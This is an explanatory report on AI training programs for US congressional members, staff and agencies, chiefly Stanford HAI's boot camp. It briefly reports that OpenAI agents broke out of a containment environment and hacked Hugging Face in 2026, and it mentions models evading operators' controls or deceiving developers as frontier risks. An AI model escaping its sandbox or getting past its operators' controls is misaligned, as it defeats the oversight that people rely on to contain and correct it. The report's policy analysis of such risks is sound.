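# AI education programs for sitting legislators, staffers and regulators

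## What are these programs, and whom do they teach?

AI education programs for public officials are courses, boot camps and briefings that teach legislators, their aides, civil servants and regulators about artificial intelligence. The teachers come from universities, think tanks, campaign groups, trade associations and governments. Such programs now run in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They train people who already hold government jobs. The main alternative is placement, which puts a new person with AI expertise into a government office, usually on a paid fellowship.

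Officials vary widely in their experience with AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they did not use AI or had rarely used it. Rep. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI". Rep. Don Beyer, who is 76, had gone back to school for a master's degree in machine learning. The reporters collected remarks rather than running a survey, so their count can't be generalized to Congress as a whole, but the examples show the range of experience that any course has to accommodate.

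### Who writes AI rules

Members are the elected or appointed legislators: US representatives and senators, British MPs and peers, and members of the European Parliament. They propose and amend bills, question witnesses and vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Roles and Duties of a Member of Congress* explains that US members have no written job description and set their own priorities. Expertise is therefore uneven. In a joint statement by five representatives, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Sean Casten of Illinois says he trusts his own judgment on energy technology but "cannot claim the same level of expertise on cybersecurity".

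Members rely on the staffers in their personal offices, which are small. The Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's nonpartisan research arm, identified typical duties from 1,377 job advertisements. A House chief of staff supervises up to 18 full-time people, some of whom answer constituents' mail or deal with the press. A legislative assistant, who drafts bills and amendments, writes talking points and meets advocacy groups, handles between one and nine issues. A legislative counsel, usually a lawyer, handles between two and eleven. One aide may therefore cover AI along with, say, banking, telecommunications and veterans' health.

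Job advertisements describe what an office wants, which may differ from what its staff do, but an older survey summarized by LegBranch points the same way. It found that the average legislative staffer worked on two to six issue areas every day and that average tenure on Capitol Hill was 3.1 years. Staffers therefore have little time for a course and will probably leave Congress within a few years of taking it.

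Even a specialist has to cover many subjects. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) lists her duties, which included technical analysis of AI bills, meetings with companies and federal agencies, and work on NASA, commercial space and aviation legislation.

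According to *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003), committee staffers prepare hearings, write committee reports and assist at markups, where a committee goes through a bill and amends it. When a committee is considering an AI bill, its aides work on the text itself, so an hour of teaching could have more effect there than in a personal office, where an aide may deal with AI once a month.

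Civil servants and regulators work on laws before and after the legislature does. British civil servants prepare the bills that ministers bring to Parliament, and European Commission officials draft the proposals that the European Parliament and the member states then amend. In the US, Congress often legislates in broad terms and leaves federal agencies to write the detailed rules. Regulators apply the laws and rules to particular companies by requesting documents, investigating and imposing penalties. For this they need to know which documents to request and whether the answers make sense, while a legislator can manage with a general idea of what a rule is for.

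### Formats

Five formats account for most of the teaching. The lengths below are typical ones, and individual programs depart from them.

| Format | Typical length | Usual audience |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | One session, often under an hour | One member's office or a small group |
| Seminar series | An hour or two at a time, over weeks or months | Staffers, sometimes members |
| Boot camp | Several full days, usually away from the office | Mid-level and senior staffers |
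| Online course | A few hours to several weeks, at the learner's own pace | Civil servants and regulators |
| In-house civil-service training | Anything from a short module to a course of several days | Employees of a department or agency |

The kind of program people get depends largely on how much time they have. Members of Congress seldom have more than an hour, so they get briefings. Staffers can sometimes leave Washington for the three days of Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*, and the university pays for their flights and lodging. Congress also does a little teaching itself. Its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), holds weekly information sessions on science and technology for congressional staff, as its acting head told a Senate subcommittee (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

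### Three kinds of teaching

"AI training" can mean three quite different things.

Use training teaches officials to work with AI tools. Staffers already use chatbots to write speeches, manage constituents' mail and draft questions for hearings, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, and the House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, the technology offices of the two chambers have approved tools without providing much training, partly because they want each member to decide how far to go in using them. In the summer of 2026, the office of Rep. Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary that opened with gibberish, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:" because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's entire answer, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)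 reported. A lesson in use training would cover what to check in a chatbot's draft before it leaves the office.

Policy training teaches officials about the technology so that they can govern it. A lesson might start with AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers of generative AI to describe the data they trained it on. Wagstaff notes that xAI has sued, arguing that the law would force it to reveal proprietary information. To judge that dispute, a staffer has to know what training data is, how developers collect it, and how much detail a description could give before it helped a competitor, none of which comes from learning to use a chatbot.

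The third kind covers frontier AI risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, either because people misuse them (to build weapons or mount cyberattacks) or because humans lose control of them. In 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) cites that break-in and an intrusion into Australia's national healthcare database the same year.

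The same essay describes a draft bill that would make good material for a lesson. Lobbyists for AI companies have been showing lawmakers the bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A class could discuss what pre-release test would show that a model met this threshold, and who would run it. Strictly speaking, this kind of teaching is a branch of policy training, but it needs its own name because a policy course can spend three days on privacy, bias and copyright without covering it.

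A program can succeed at one of the three without affecting the others. Members of Congress disagree about how far the three overlap. Senator John Hickenlooper told Otterbein and colleagues that he uses AI "for everything" and could hardly believe that some senators do not. Rep. Frank Pallone said through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should control it. Pallone has a point, since most laws govern things that the legislators who wrote them have never handled. But using AI tools does correct crude ideas of what they can and cannot do, which is probably the best argument for teaching legislators to use AI as preparation for making policy. That argument is weaker in the Senate, because training on the approved products gives senators no practice with the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress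 confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices have chatbots such as ChatGPT but no permission to use those tools.

### Why outsiders do so much of the teaching in the US

Congress created its own source of technology advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972, after a decade of complaints that lawmakers depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. One sponsor, Rep. Chuck Mosher, described members as "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In its final year it had about 200 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007).

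In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to shrink the government cut off the office's funding, though the law that created it is still in force. Critics had complained that its reports arrived too late for the legislative calendar and that some were biased, but their main objection was that the audit office, the research service, the National Academies and the universities could do the same work. Those bodies now do much of this work, and the universities' share includes the boot camps.

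GAO took on the largest part. Congress directed it to build up technology assessment from 2002, and in 2019 GAO opened a dedicated science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Of the 44 technology assessments that Brown listed as finished or under way since 2019, eight have AI in the title. They cover topics such as drug development, medical diagnostics, cybersecurity and the data behind generative AI. None has a title about loss of human control.

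GAO is also getting smaller. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would support 3,210 full-time posts, down from 3,353 in 2026 and about 10 percent below the level at the end of fiscal 2024. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* limits hiring mainly to replacing people in the most essential positions. Demand has held up, with requests from 90 percent of the full committees of Congress in fiscal 2025.

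The Congressional Research Service has about 400 policy analysts and attorneys to cover every subject Congress legislates on, Legis1 reported after a House hearing in June 2026. Citizen Portal, in a summary of the budget discussion, said the service gives congressional offices about 75,000 custom answers a year, which would be nearly 190 for each analyst or attorney. In the service's trials of AI-written bill summaries, fewer than 3 percent of 3,000 met its standards. It has asked for $1.6 million for AI in fiscal 2027, including five permanent staff, chiefly to improve its own use of the technology. The money would do little to meet the separate need for more explanation of AI to members.

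In late October 2026, Rep. Mark Takano and four colleagues, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to revive the old office as the Congressional Office of Technology. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry could serve there for up to a year, and the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which would address the earlier complaint about slowness. The bill does not specify a budget, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). The most recent funding request was $6 million, little more than a quarter of what the original office spent in its last year, before adjusting for inflation. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and this one was introduced with about two months left in that Congress.

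### Hopes and doubts

The people who run these programs hope they will lead to better rules. Stanford HAI promises staffers the knowledge to "think critically" about regulating AI, and Rep. Sam Liccardo of California has called for Congress to "dramatically increase" its base knowledge before it legislates. The organizers also hope, more modestly, that an official who meets a difficult clause at short notice will know whom to call. Stanford advertises the chance to meet its speakers and other staffers who work on the same issues. These contacts may be the more realistic benefit for an aide who covers nine subjects, because the aide will soon forget the details of how a laboratory tests a model but can still call someone who knows them.

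Officials may not lack knowledge. A member may understand a risk well and still vote with the party, or judge that voters care more about something else. Senator Tim Kaine, who does not intentionally use AI, said that he had read a lot about it and trusted his own judgment. Advice also helps only if officials want it, as supporters of a revived technology office concede in the title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The original office had about 200 people when it closed after two decades, yet some critics complained that it served only a narrow constituency in Congress.

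The other doubt is whether the teachers are impartial. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. With 535 voting members, that is more than 350 lobbyists. Moran writes for a campaign group critical of corporate influence and wants the old office rebuilt, but readers can share the worry without sharing those politics. A company that explains its own product to a legislator also chooses which dangers to mention. Universities and campaign groups have funders with their own views, and a staffer new to the subject would find it hard to notice what a lesson has left out.

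## What does Stanford's boot camp teach congressional staff?

Stanford's three-day course is the best documented of the American programs, because the university publishes its agendas and congressional staffers who accept a free trip have to disclose where they went and why. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) hosts the course.

### From cybersecurity to AI

Stanford's AI boot camp grew out of one on cybersecurity. Two dozen congressional staffers attended the first three-day cybersecurity course in August 2014, according to Stanford FSI's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional staffers to Silicon Valley*, an account from the university's international studies institute. They heard from 25 business and technology leaders, along with experts on privacy and intelligence. They also acted out a cyber crisis, playing officials from the White House and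 several departments and people from private companies. Russell Wald, one of the founders, later told VentureBeat that someone on the Intelligence Committee had suggested a modest target, saying it would be a service to the nation to raise staffers' general knowledge from a three to a five on a ten-point scale. Within a few years the cybersecurity course had a waiting list, according to Stanford FSI's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*.

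The program added AI in 2019. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019) describes a "Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp", with HAI as one of three sponsors. Staffers heard about bias in machine learning, tried to break into webcams in a hacking lab, and ran a fictional hospital during a ransomware attack, where they had to decide whether to pay the ransom. One participant was "100% against it" as a policy person but had to favor paying once in the hospital's position.

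HAI held the first course devoted to AI alone in August 2022, so sources disagree about the program's age. Stanford HAI (2023) dates the launch to 2019, although a photo caption in its *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits the 2019 event to the Hoover Institution, a think tank on the Stanford campus. LegiStorm, a company that compiles congressional travel records, starts its count in 2022, and the travelers' filings support that date. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* (2022) lists the purpose of one trip as attending the "inaugural" boot camp on AI. The 2022 date is better for judging the AI teaching, since the 2019 course spent much of its time on hacking and ransomware.

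In 2024, HAI also held a state version, the California State Boot Camp on AI, with Stanford's economic policy institute and its regulation lab.

### Who attends

Each course is about the size of a school class.

| Year | Count from travel filings | Stanford's count | Party balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (with cybersecurity) | none | 24 | not given |
| 2022 | 24 | 24 | 13 Democratic, 11 Republican |
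| 2023 | 32 | 28 | 15 Democratic, 16 Republican |
| 2024 | 27 | none | 13 Democratic, 13 Republican |
| 2025 | none | 24 | not given |
| 2026 | none | 24 biographies | 11 Democratic, 10 Republican, 3 committee staff with no party given |

The filing counts and the party figures for 2022 to 2024 come from LegiStorm. Its party figures leave one person unassigned in 2023 and another in 2024. Stanford's figure for 2022 is derived from Stanford HAI's running total of 76 participants by August 2023, which is the sum of 24, 24 and 28.

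The counts differ most for 2023, when LegiStorm found 32 staffers, while Stanford and Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023) reported 28. Dropouts may explain the difference. For the 2024 course, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024) includes a pre-trip list of 18 House participants and a final list of 16, so a count based on the earlier list would be two too high. If LegiStorm used the earlier list that year, the true total was 25, the same number given in Stanford University's undated notice, *AI boot camp for policymakers*. That explanation is a guess, and the differences are too small to matter much.

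Wald told VentureBeat that he personally strives for a bipartisan group, and HAI also looks for a mix of race, gender and chamber. It wants staff from members' personal offices as well as from the obvious committees.

Applications open in April for a course in August. Stanford HAI asks for mid-level and senior staffers, requires them to attend in person, and turns away congressional fellows because it wants permanent staff. This rule would exclude someone like Wagstaff, an AI specialist on a temporary placement in a senator's office. But a fellow who later gets a permanent job can apply. Charlie Mlcek, who attended in 2026, had been an AI policy fellow with a House committee before Rep. Bob Latta hired him.

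House staffers also need permission from the House Ethics Committee, which approved one aide's 2024 trip a week before departure. The university spent about $1,600 on that aide's travel, lodging and meals. It could teach the same material more cheaply in Washington, but Wald refuses to because "life is going to intervene" there. Staffers who fly to California are more likely to stay for all three days.

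Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains biographies of the 24 people expected to attend that year, 14 from the House and 10 from the Senate. Eleven of the biographies mention AI as part of the person's work. The rest describe jobs in fields such as energy, health, defense and appropriations.

A few of the 24 were close to the drafting of AI law. Will Burns works for Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to revive Congress's technology office. Burns was helping to write bills for a national AI framework, including on model regulation and federal preemption, which lets federal law override state law. Sydney Hess supports Senator Mark Kelly's AI road map. Joel Burke runs the AI portfolio for Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services Committee. Daniel Park, counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, is the only one whose biography mentions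 an interest in "AI alignment and control", the research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and keeping people in charge of them.

### Three days in August 2026

HAI's director, James Landay, opened the course on Monday, August 10, with a session on human-centered AI, the idea that developers should involve users, affected communities and experts from outside computing early in the design of a system. The next hour covered how developers acquire and clean data and how bias enters through proxies, such as a ZIP code that stands in for race. The third session explained how computing power limits what an AI system can do, how much energy it takes, and why countries compete over chips. The next two sessions, each an hour long, covered safe and robust AI and then governance. The governance speakers included Rob Reich, a political theorist who had advised the US government's AI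 Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025. Over dinner, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about automation and jobs.

Tuesday's sessions were mostly about how AI is used. The healthcare session covered faster diagnosis, new treatments, and the unsettled question of who is liable when an AI tool contributes to a mistake. Staffers then toured Stanford's robotics center and attended a session on robots. In the afternoon they discussed AI in schools, where personal tutoring has to be weighed against children's privacy, and AI in government agencies, where a shortage of skilled staff can delay a project as easily as the technology can. In the last session, speakers from two investment firms and Google DeepMind discussed business. At dinner, speakers including Nvidia's chief executive discussed how to design and assemble the whole chain of AI technology in the United States.

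On Wednesday the group visited SLAC, a national laboratory run from Stanford, before a session on AI in scientific research. The next session covered whether the electricity supply can keep up with AI. National security got 90 minutes, more than any other subject that day. A panel of lawyers then discussed how to apply pre-internet statutes to AI. The final session covered AI agents that could book a user's travel or order prescription refills. The evening talk was about coming advances and how society might benefit from them.

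### How much of it concerns frontier AI risk

The agenda has 15 numbered sessions. Fourteen last an hour and the national security session lasts an hour and a half, for a total of 15.5 hours, not counting visits, meals and evening talks.

| Main subject | Sessions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI in particular fields | Healthcare, robotics, education, government services, science | 5 |
| What AI runs on | Data, chips, electricity | 3 |
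| Law and governance | Governance of AI, updating old law | 2 |
| National security | Strategic competition and intelligence | 1.5 |
| Safety and reliability | Mitigating risk | 1 |
| AI agents | How agents work and what they may change | 1 |
| Industry | The role of business | 1 |
| Design principles | Human-centered AI | 1 |

Only one session, about 6 percent of the time, has a title about mitigating risk. According to Stanford HAI's description, it concerned "safety-critical systems such as driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft". One of the two speakers, Mykel Kochenderfer, is an aeronautics professor whose early work led to a collision-avoidance program for aircraft. Some lessons from this kind of safety engineering apply widely, such as the need to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. But a car that misreads a road sign is a different problem from a general-purpose model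 that helps someone build a weapon or works around its operators' controls. Engineers know what a car should do and can count its failures per mile, whereas no such record exists for the worst outcomes with frontier AI.

Three more sessions could have dealt with frontier AI risk. The governance session probably came closest, since it covered government institutes that evaluate AI and laws that put guardrails around model development. The agents session's description lists "security vulnerabilities, and delegation of control" among its concerns, and the moderator, Andy Zhang, had led development of a test of how well AI agents can hack. The national security session's description is mainly about espionage, but misuse of AI would have fitted there too.

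With the risk session, these sessions total 4.5 hours, or 29 percent of the program. That figure is generous because it assumes the speakers devoted all four sessions entirely to frontier AI risk. None of the 15 descriptions mentions biological weapons or models that deceive their developers. The phrase "frontier AI" appears in only one session title, the one about electricity.

Printed session descriptions are weak evidence of what people said in the room, and these are weaker than most because Stanford reuses them. The description of the risk session is almost identical to the one in the 2024 syllabus Stanford filed with the U.S. House of Representatives. The national security text also appears in Stanford HAI's *2024 Congressional Boot Camp* (2024). The 2026 booklet puts the first day's descriptions under the heading "Monday, August 11", the opening day of the 2025 course.

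Speakers certainly go beyond the text. In the 2025 national security session, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, warned of malicious use of AI and of losing control of advanced systems. He recommended that the United States and China look for common ground on such dangers, as the Cold War powers did on arms control, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power* (2025). Kahl was on the panel again in 2026. But a governance panel can easily spend its hour on copyright. Recordings would show what each panel covered, but those featured on the program's page are all from earlier years: panels on business and open innovation, and a keynote on democracy.

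### What the 2026 course left out

The biggest change from the year before is that the 2026 agenda has no crisis simulation. Stanford HAI (2025) advertised a three-hour simulation of the National Security Council, the body that advises the president on security and foreign policy, in which staffers would have to deal with the deployment of AI in a crisis. The 2024 agenda describes the exercise in the most detail. Stanford HAI set it in the Taiwan Strait that year and ran it in two 90-minute phases with a working lunch between them.

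The scenario was about whether to use AI for national security, so dropping it probably removed little teaching about AI that escapes human control. But the scenario was the only part of the course in which staffers had to make a decision together under pressure and deal with the consequences for the next 90 minutes. The same format would work well for teaching frontier AI risk. A new scenario could be based on the break-in at Hugging Face, with staffers playing the agencies that have to decide what to order the developer to do and learning which of those orders the law allows.

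The 2026 boot camp also seems to have dropped the basic introduction to AI. In 2022 and 2024, the computer scientist Peter Norvig opened the course with "Mapping the AI Landscape", which in 2024 explained neural networks, computing power and the main techniques. A later session each year covered foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many uses. The 2026 agenda lists neither session, although Landay or others may have taught the same material. That could be a loss for aides who usually work on health or energy, because the sessions on chips, agents and governance are harder to follow without the introduction.

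Chips, robotics, electricity and agents now have their own sessions, which they didn't in 2022, while the separate sessions on deepfakes and on the arts have been dropped. Kochenderfer teaches the hour on risk, as he did in Stanford HAI's first AI-only course, and its title hasn't changed since then.

### Is the course too broad?

The boot camp deliberately covers many subjects because, Stanford HAI argues, AI "is not solely a technical matter", and understanding its effects takes economics, law, medicine and political science as well as computer science. Wald told VentureBeat that AI has spread well beyond the science and technology committees, and that staffers who handle health or labor will have to deal with it whether or not they are technologists. The boot camp aims to teach them what AI can and cannot do and how it affects society. Wald thinks asking them to build a model would be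 counterproductive, and he says HAI is not trying to tell them what to do about AI.

The way Congress divides up its work supports offering a broad course. No House member appears to employ an aide who works only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Republican, is about to hire the first. An aide who covers health policy will use an hour on diagnostic tools sooner than an hour on loss of control, and a narrower course might not attract that aide.

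Still, one hour on risk seems short given what Congress was doing at the time. Four weeks after the course ended, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described growing concern among lawmakers that developers were losing control of frontier models. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to people with knowledge of the talks. Cruz's national security adviser was on Stanford's list for August. The following week, a bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to respond to recent "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

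Aides who work on a bill of this kind need to know what testing before release can detect, how a developer might miss a dangerous ability, and what evidence would justify keeping a model off the market. Aides who don't help draft it will still have to advise a member on how to vote. Frontier AI risk therefore belongs in a general course as much as healthcare does.

Stanford could spend more time on risk and still keep the boot camp broad. In 2026, robotics had a 55-minute tour and an hour-long session, almost twice the time given to risk. If HAI kept the tour but used the other hour to teach how developers test frontier models and what those tests miss, the time for risk would double, and the sessions on health, schools and government services could stay as they are.

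## What other AI training reaches US lawmakers, staff and agencies?

Between September and December 2023, senators held nine AI Insight Forums to educate themselves and their colleagues, including an entire session on December 6 about the worst risks of AI. Most other American programs teach the people who work for legislators and agencies. Think tanks run courses for staffers, trainers show congressional offices how to use chatbots, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying, runs classes for its employees.

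### The Senate's AI forums

Each forum had more than 20 experts from companies, government, universities, think tanks, unions, civil society, the military and venture capital, according to Wagstaff's *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A committee hearing usually has about three witnesses. All senators and their staff could attend the forums, but the public could not. The topics included innovation, jobs, civil rights, elections, privacy, copyright and national security, so the forums were mostly policy training, with one session on frontier AI risk.

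Meeting behind closed doors let senators ask basic questions without looking foolish on television. The number of speakers was a bigger problem. If 20 people share an hour equally, each gets three minutes, enough to state a position but not to teach anyone how developers test a model.

Written statements gave senators and staff more material. *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023) described three ways AI far beyond human ability could cause a catastrophe. It could behave in ways its developers never intended, for example by launching weapons. A terrorist group or hostile state could use it to design a pathogen. Or it could upset the balance between nuclear powers, because a system that assessed how well an enemy could retaliate might make war more likely even if it worked as planned.

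Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was skeptical of the more dramatic claims about AI and compared them in a statement with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But experts disagreed about AI, and policymakers had no way to know who was right, so Omaar thought they should prepare anyway. Omaar proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would develop tests for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), watch for its arrival and plan a response.

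The collider comparison is weak. Physicists could rule out the danger using well-tested theory and the fact that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Omaar noted in the same statement that AI safety research was still young, so nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. Even so, the statement would have given a staffer a clearer list of frontier AI risks than Stanford's printed session descriptions do.

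In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap for legislation, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* lists the roadmap's priorities as innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability. These closely match the forum topics, but senators chose those topics before the experts spoke, so the match is poor evidence that they learned anything. According to Wagstaff's summary, senators of both parties agreed to fund research and standards, support worker training, and develop requirements, including testing, for high-risk uses of AI on a case-by-case basis.

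The laws that followed were narrower. Wagstaff's list of AI provisions from that Congress includes a trial of AI in aerial refueling, automation in Navy shipyards, a prize competition for watermarking and a study of AI in nuclear inspections. The next Congress banned posting intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent, and gave the Defense Department about $1.4 billion for AI. The item closest to frontier AI risk is a Pentagon program that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. Nothing on the list requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. There is no sign in the list that the December forum changed what senators passed, though they may have understood the risk and disagreed about the remedy, so the forum didn't necessarily fail to teach them.

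Members can also get AI training in their own offices. The campaign group ControlAI briefs legislators on frontier AI risk, and trainers from the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works with legislatures, show some members how to use chatbots.

### Think-tank courses for staffers

The most basic staff course is AI 101, which the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, launched in 2024 with Google as its lead sponsor. Staffers take its online workshops when they have time, and learn the history of AI, the common terms, and how AI differs from machine learning and big data. Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions advised on the curriculum. The center announced no enrollment target. AI 101 would give a health or energy aide the introduction that Stanford's 2026 agenda lacked, but it would not prepare anyone to judge a company's claims about a frontier model.

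The Wilson Center, a research institution that Congress founded in 1968, started its Tech Labs in 2016. By early 2025, more than 1,200 staffers from Capitol Hill and federal agencies had taken part. Each lab was free and consisted of six two-hour Friday sessions. Participants did hands-on exercises, acted out crises and held debates, and could stay afterward to meet one another. For 2025, the center scheduled two versions open to congressional staff.

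| Session | Congressional AI Lab | Advanced AI Lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI 101 | AI development and the frontier |
| 2 | Hands-on machine learning and its uses | AI safety and security |
| 3 | Computational governance | AI and open source |
| 4 | National security, AI and innovation | AI and science |
| 5 | China and AI | AI and cybersecurity |
| 6 | AI 102: emerging research and applications | Deepfakes |

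The advanced lab spent two of its 12 hours on frontier development and two on safety and security, twice the length of Stanford's session on risk. But no session in the congressional lab has safety in its title, so a beginner might have to take a second six-week course to learn about it, and an aide with nine issues to cover is unlikely to have time.

An executive order in March 2025 then reduced the Wilson Center, which hosted the Tech Labs, to the minimum that the law requires (Bravender 2025, *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*). In early April about 130 employees went on leave and lost access to their email (Daily Sabah, *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*). On April 7, with three of the advanced lab's six Friday sessions remaining, the center told supporters that it would cancel its upcoming programs (Bravender 2025, *Trump-targeted DC think tank cancels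 programs*).

Meridian International Center, a Washington nonprofit that works on diplomacy, took over the Wilson Center's Tech Labs and held a reception to mark the move in October 2025 (Meridian International Center, *Tech Labs Reception*). The Wilson Center has since restarted a six-week fellowship for congressional staff (Bravender, 2026, *DOGE-targeted think tank restarts fellowships*), but the Tech Labs have stayed at Meridian.

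Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs* reports 1,500 alumni. That total includes agency employees and people who studied cybersecurity, and anyone who finished before late 2022 did so before ChatGPT was released. The number of congressional aides recently taught about frontier AI must be far smaller.

Meridian International Center ran its advanced AI lab again on six Fridays between September 25 and November 6, 2026. Applicants had to have taken Meridian's first AI lab or show earlier training. The course covered cybersecurity, scientific discovery, economic effects, safety and deepfakes. Participants also tested AI models on realistic scenarios, and the lab is one of the few courses that combine practice with teaching about safety. Meridian has also announced a two-day trial version for diplomats that includes AI safety.

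Other courses are shorter or have a declared point of view. Georgetown Law's *2025 Tech Foundations for Government Staff* (2025) was a two-day class for congressional and agency staff that covered how machine learning works, theories of AI regulation and the main questions facing the federal government. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* lasts six weeks and ran for the second time in 2026. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, teaches its own research through "a market-oriented lens", and the themes include "the pitfalls of picking winners and losers".

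All these courses are voluntary, so they tend to attract aides who are already curious about AI. Meridian tries to reach a wider group by accepting staff who don't handle technology, but aides who think AI isn't part of their job probably won't spend six Friday afternoons on it.

### Teaching Congress to use chatbots

Training in how to use AI can reach some of those aides, because a chief of staff can call the whole office to it. POPVOX Foundation trains one office at a time. Its managing director, Aubrey Wilson, told AEI that staffers at a large briefing are often uncomfortable asking their real questions. In an office session, the Washington team sits around a conference table, sometimes with the member's district staff.

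The trainer begins with the rules of the chamber and the office. If the office has no policy on AI, the chief of staff can use the session to discuss one. The trainer then explains what a language model is and how to write a good prompt, and opens the approved chatbots to show how their answers differ. Many staffers have never typed a prompt. One early favorite was asking for bill titles that make a good acronym. Wilson prefers to show staff how a chatbot can rewrite a complicated funding proposal in language that people in the district would understand.

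By April 2025 Wilson had helped train dozens of offices, according to the Washington Examiner. Congress has more than 500 members' offices, so most had probably not had a session by then. Some offices get help from a specialist on staff. For example, Wagstaff's duties as an AI fellow in Senator Mark Kelly's office included training colleagues to use AI.

The House now offers AI training too. Microsoft, which sells the House its Copilot chatbot, has taught the sessions since February 2026, according to Wilson's *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). Wilson told the House subcommittee that funds Congress that staff in every session still felt behind, unsure what the rules allowed and overwhelmed about where to start. The House's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or money. Wilson asked for $1 million for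 an independent House office, with six people to run training, hold office hours and visit members' offices.

Wilson's testimony calls for some caution because Wilson was arguing for a budget. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, reports much the same confusion. Most of the staffers interviewed did not know the rules, and a former senior aide called his office's use of chatbots a "free-for-all". Only about half of the House's 6,000 Copilot licenses were in use.

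Staff could learn the House rules on AI in a few minutes. They may not give a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' information, use it to make deepfakes or personnel decisions, or let it finalize legislation. The first guidance came out of a private 2024 meeting of about 150 chiefs of staff. The Committee on House Administration (2024) also brought in officials from the General Services Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to share what they knew with the people writing AI policies for Congress.

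In theory, an aide who breaks the House or Senate rules could lose their job or go to prison, but nobody the reporters interviewed could name a penalty that had been imposed. Some members have made their own rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin requires her staff to take AI training, forbids them to use AI for finished products such as speeches, and has her office run unannounced checks.

The Senate publishes less about its rules. Wilson told FedScoop that in October 2025 it adopted two levels of approval, one for tools that handle only non-sensitive data and another for tools that handle official Senate data (*ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*). In 2026, Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini became the first tools approved for official Senate data. Anthropic's Claude is approved in the House but not in the Senate.

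Every Senate employee can use Copilot and get a free license for either ChatGPT or Gemini, according to the memo in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. The memo links to a Copilot training course. Copilot cannot search Senate files or email on its own and has access only to what an employee puts in a prompt. This protects the Senate's data but gives staff little experience with AI systems that search for information and act without a prompt at each step. The Senate's lack of access to the most advanced tools, which NPR reported in September 2026, limits that experience further.

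### Does using a chatbot teach anything about risk?

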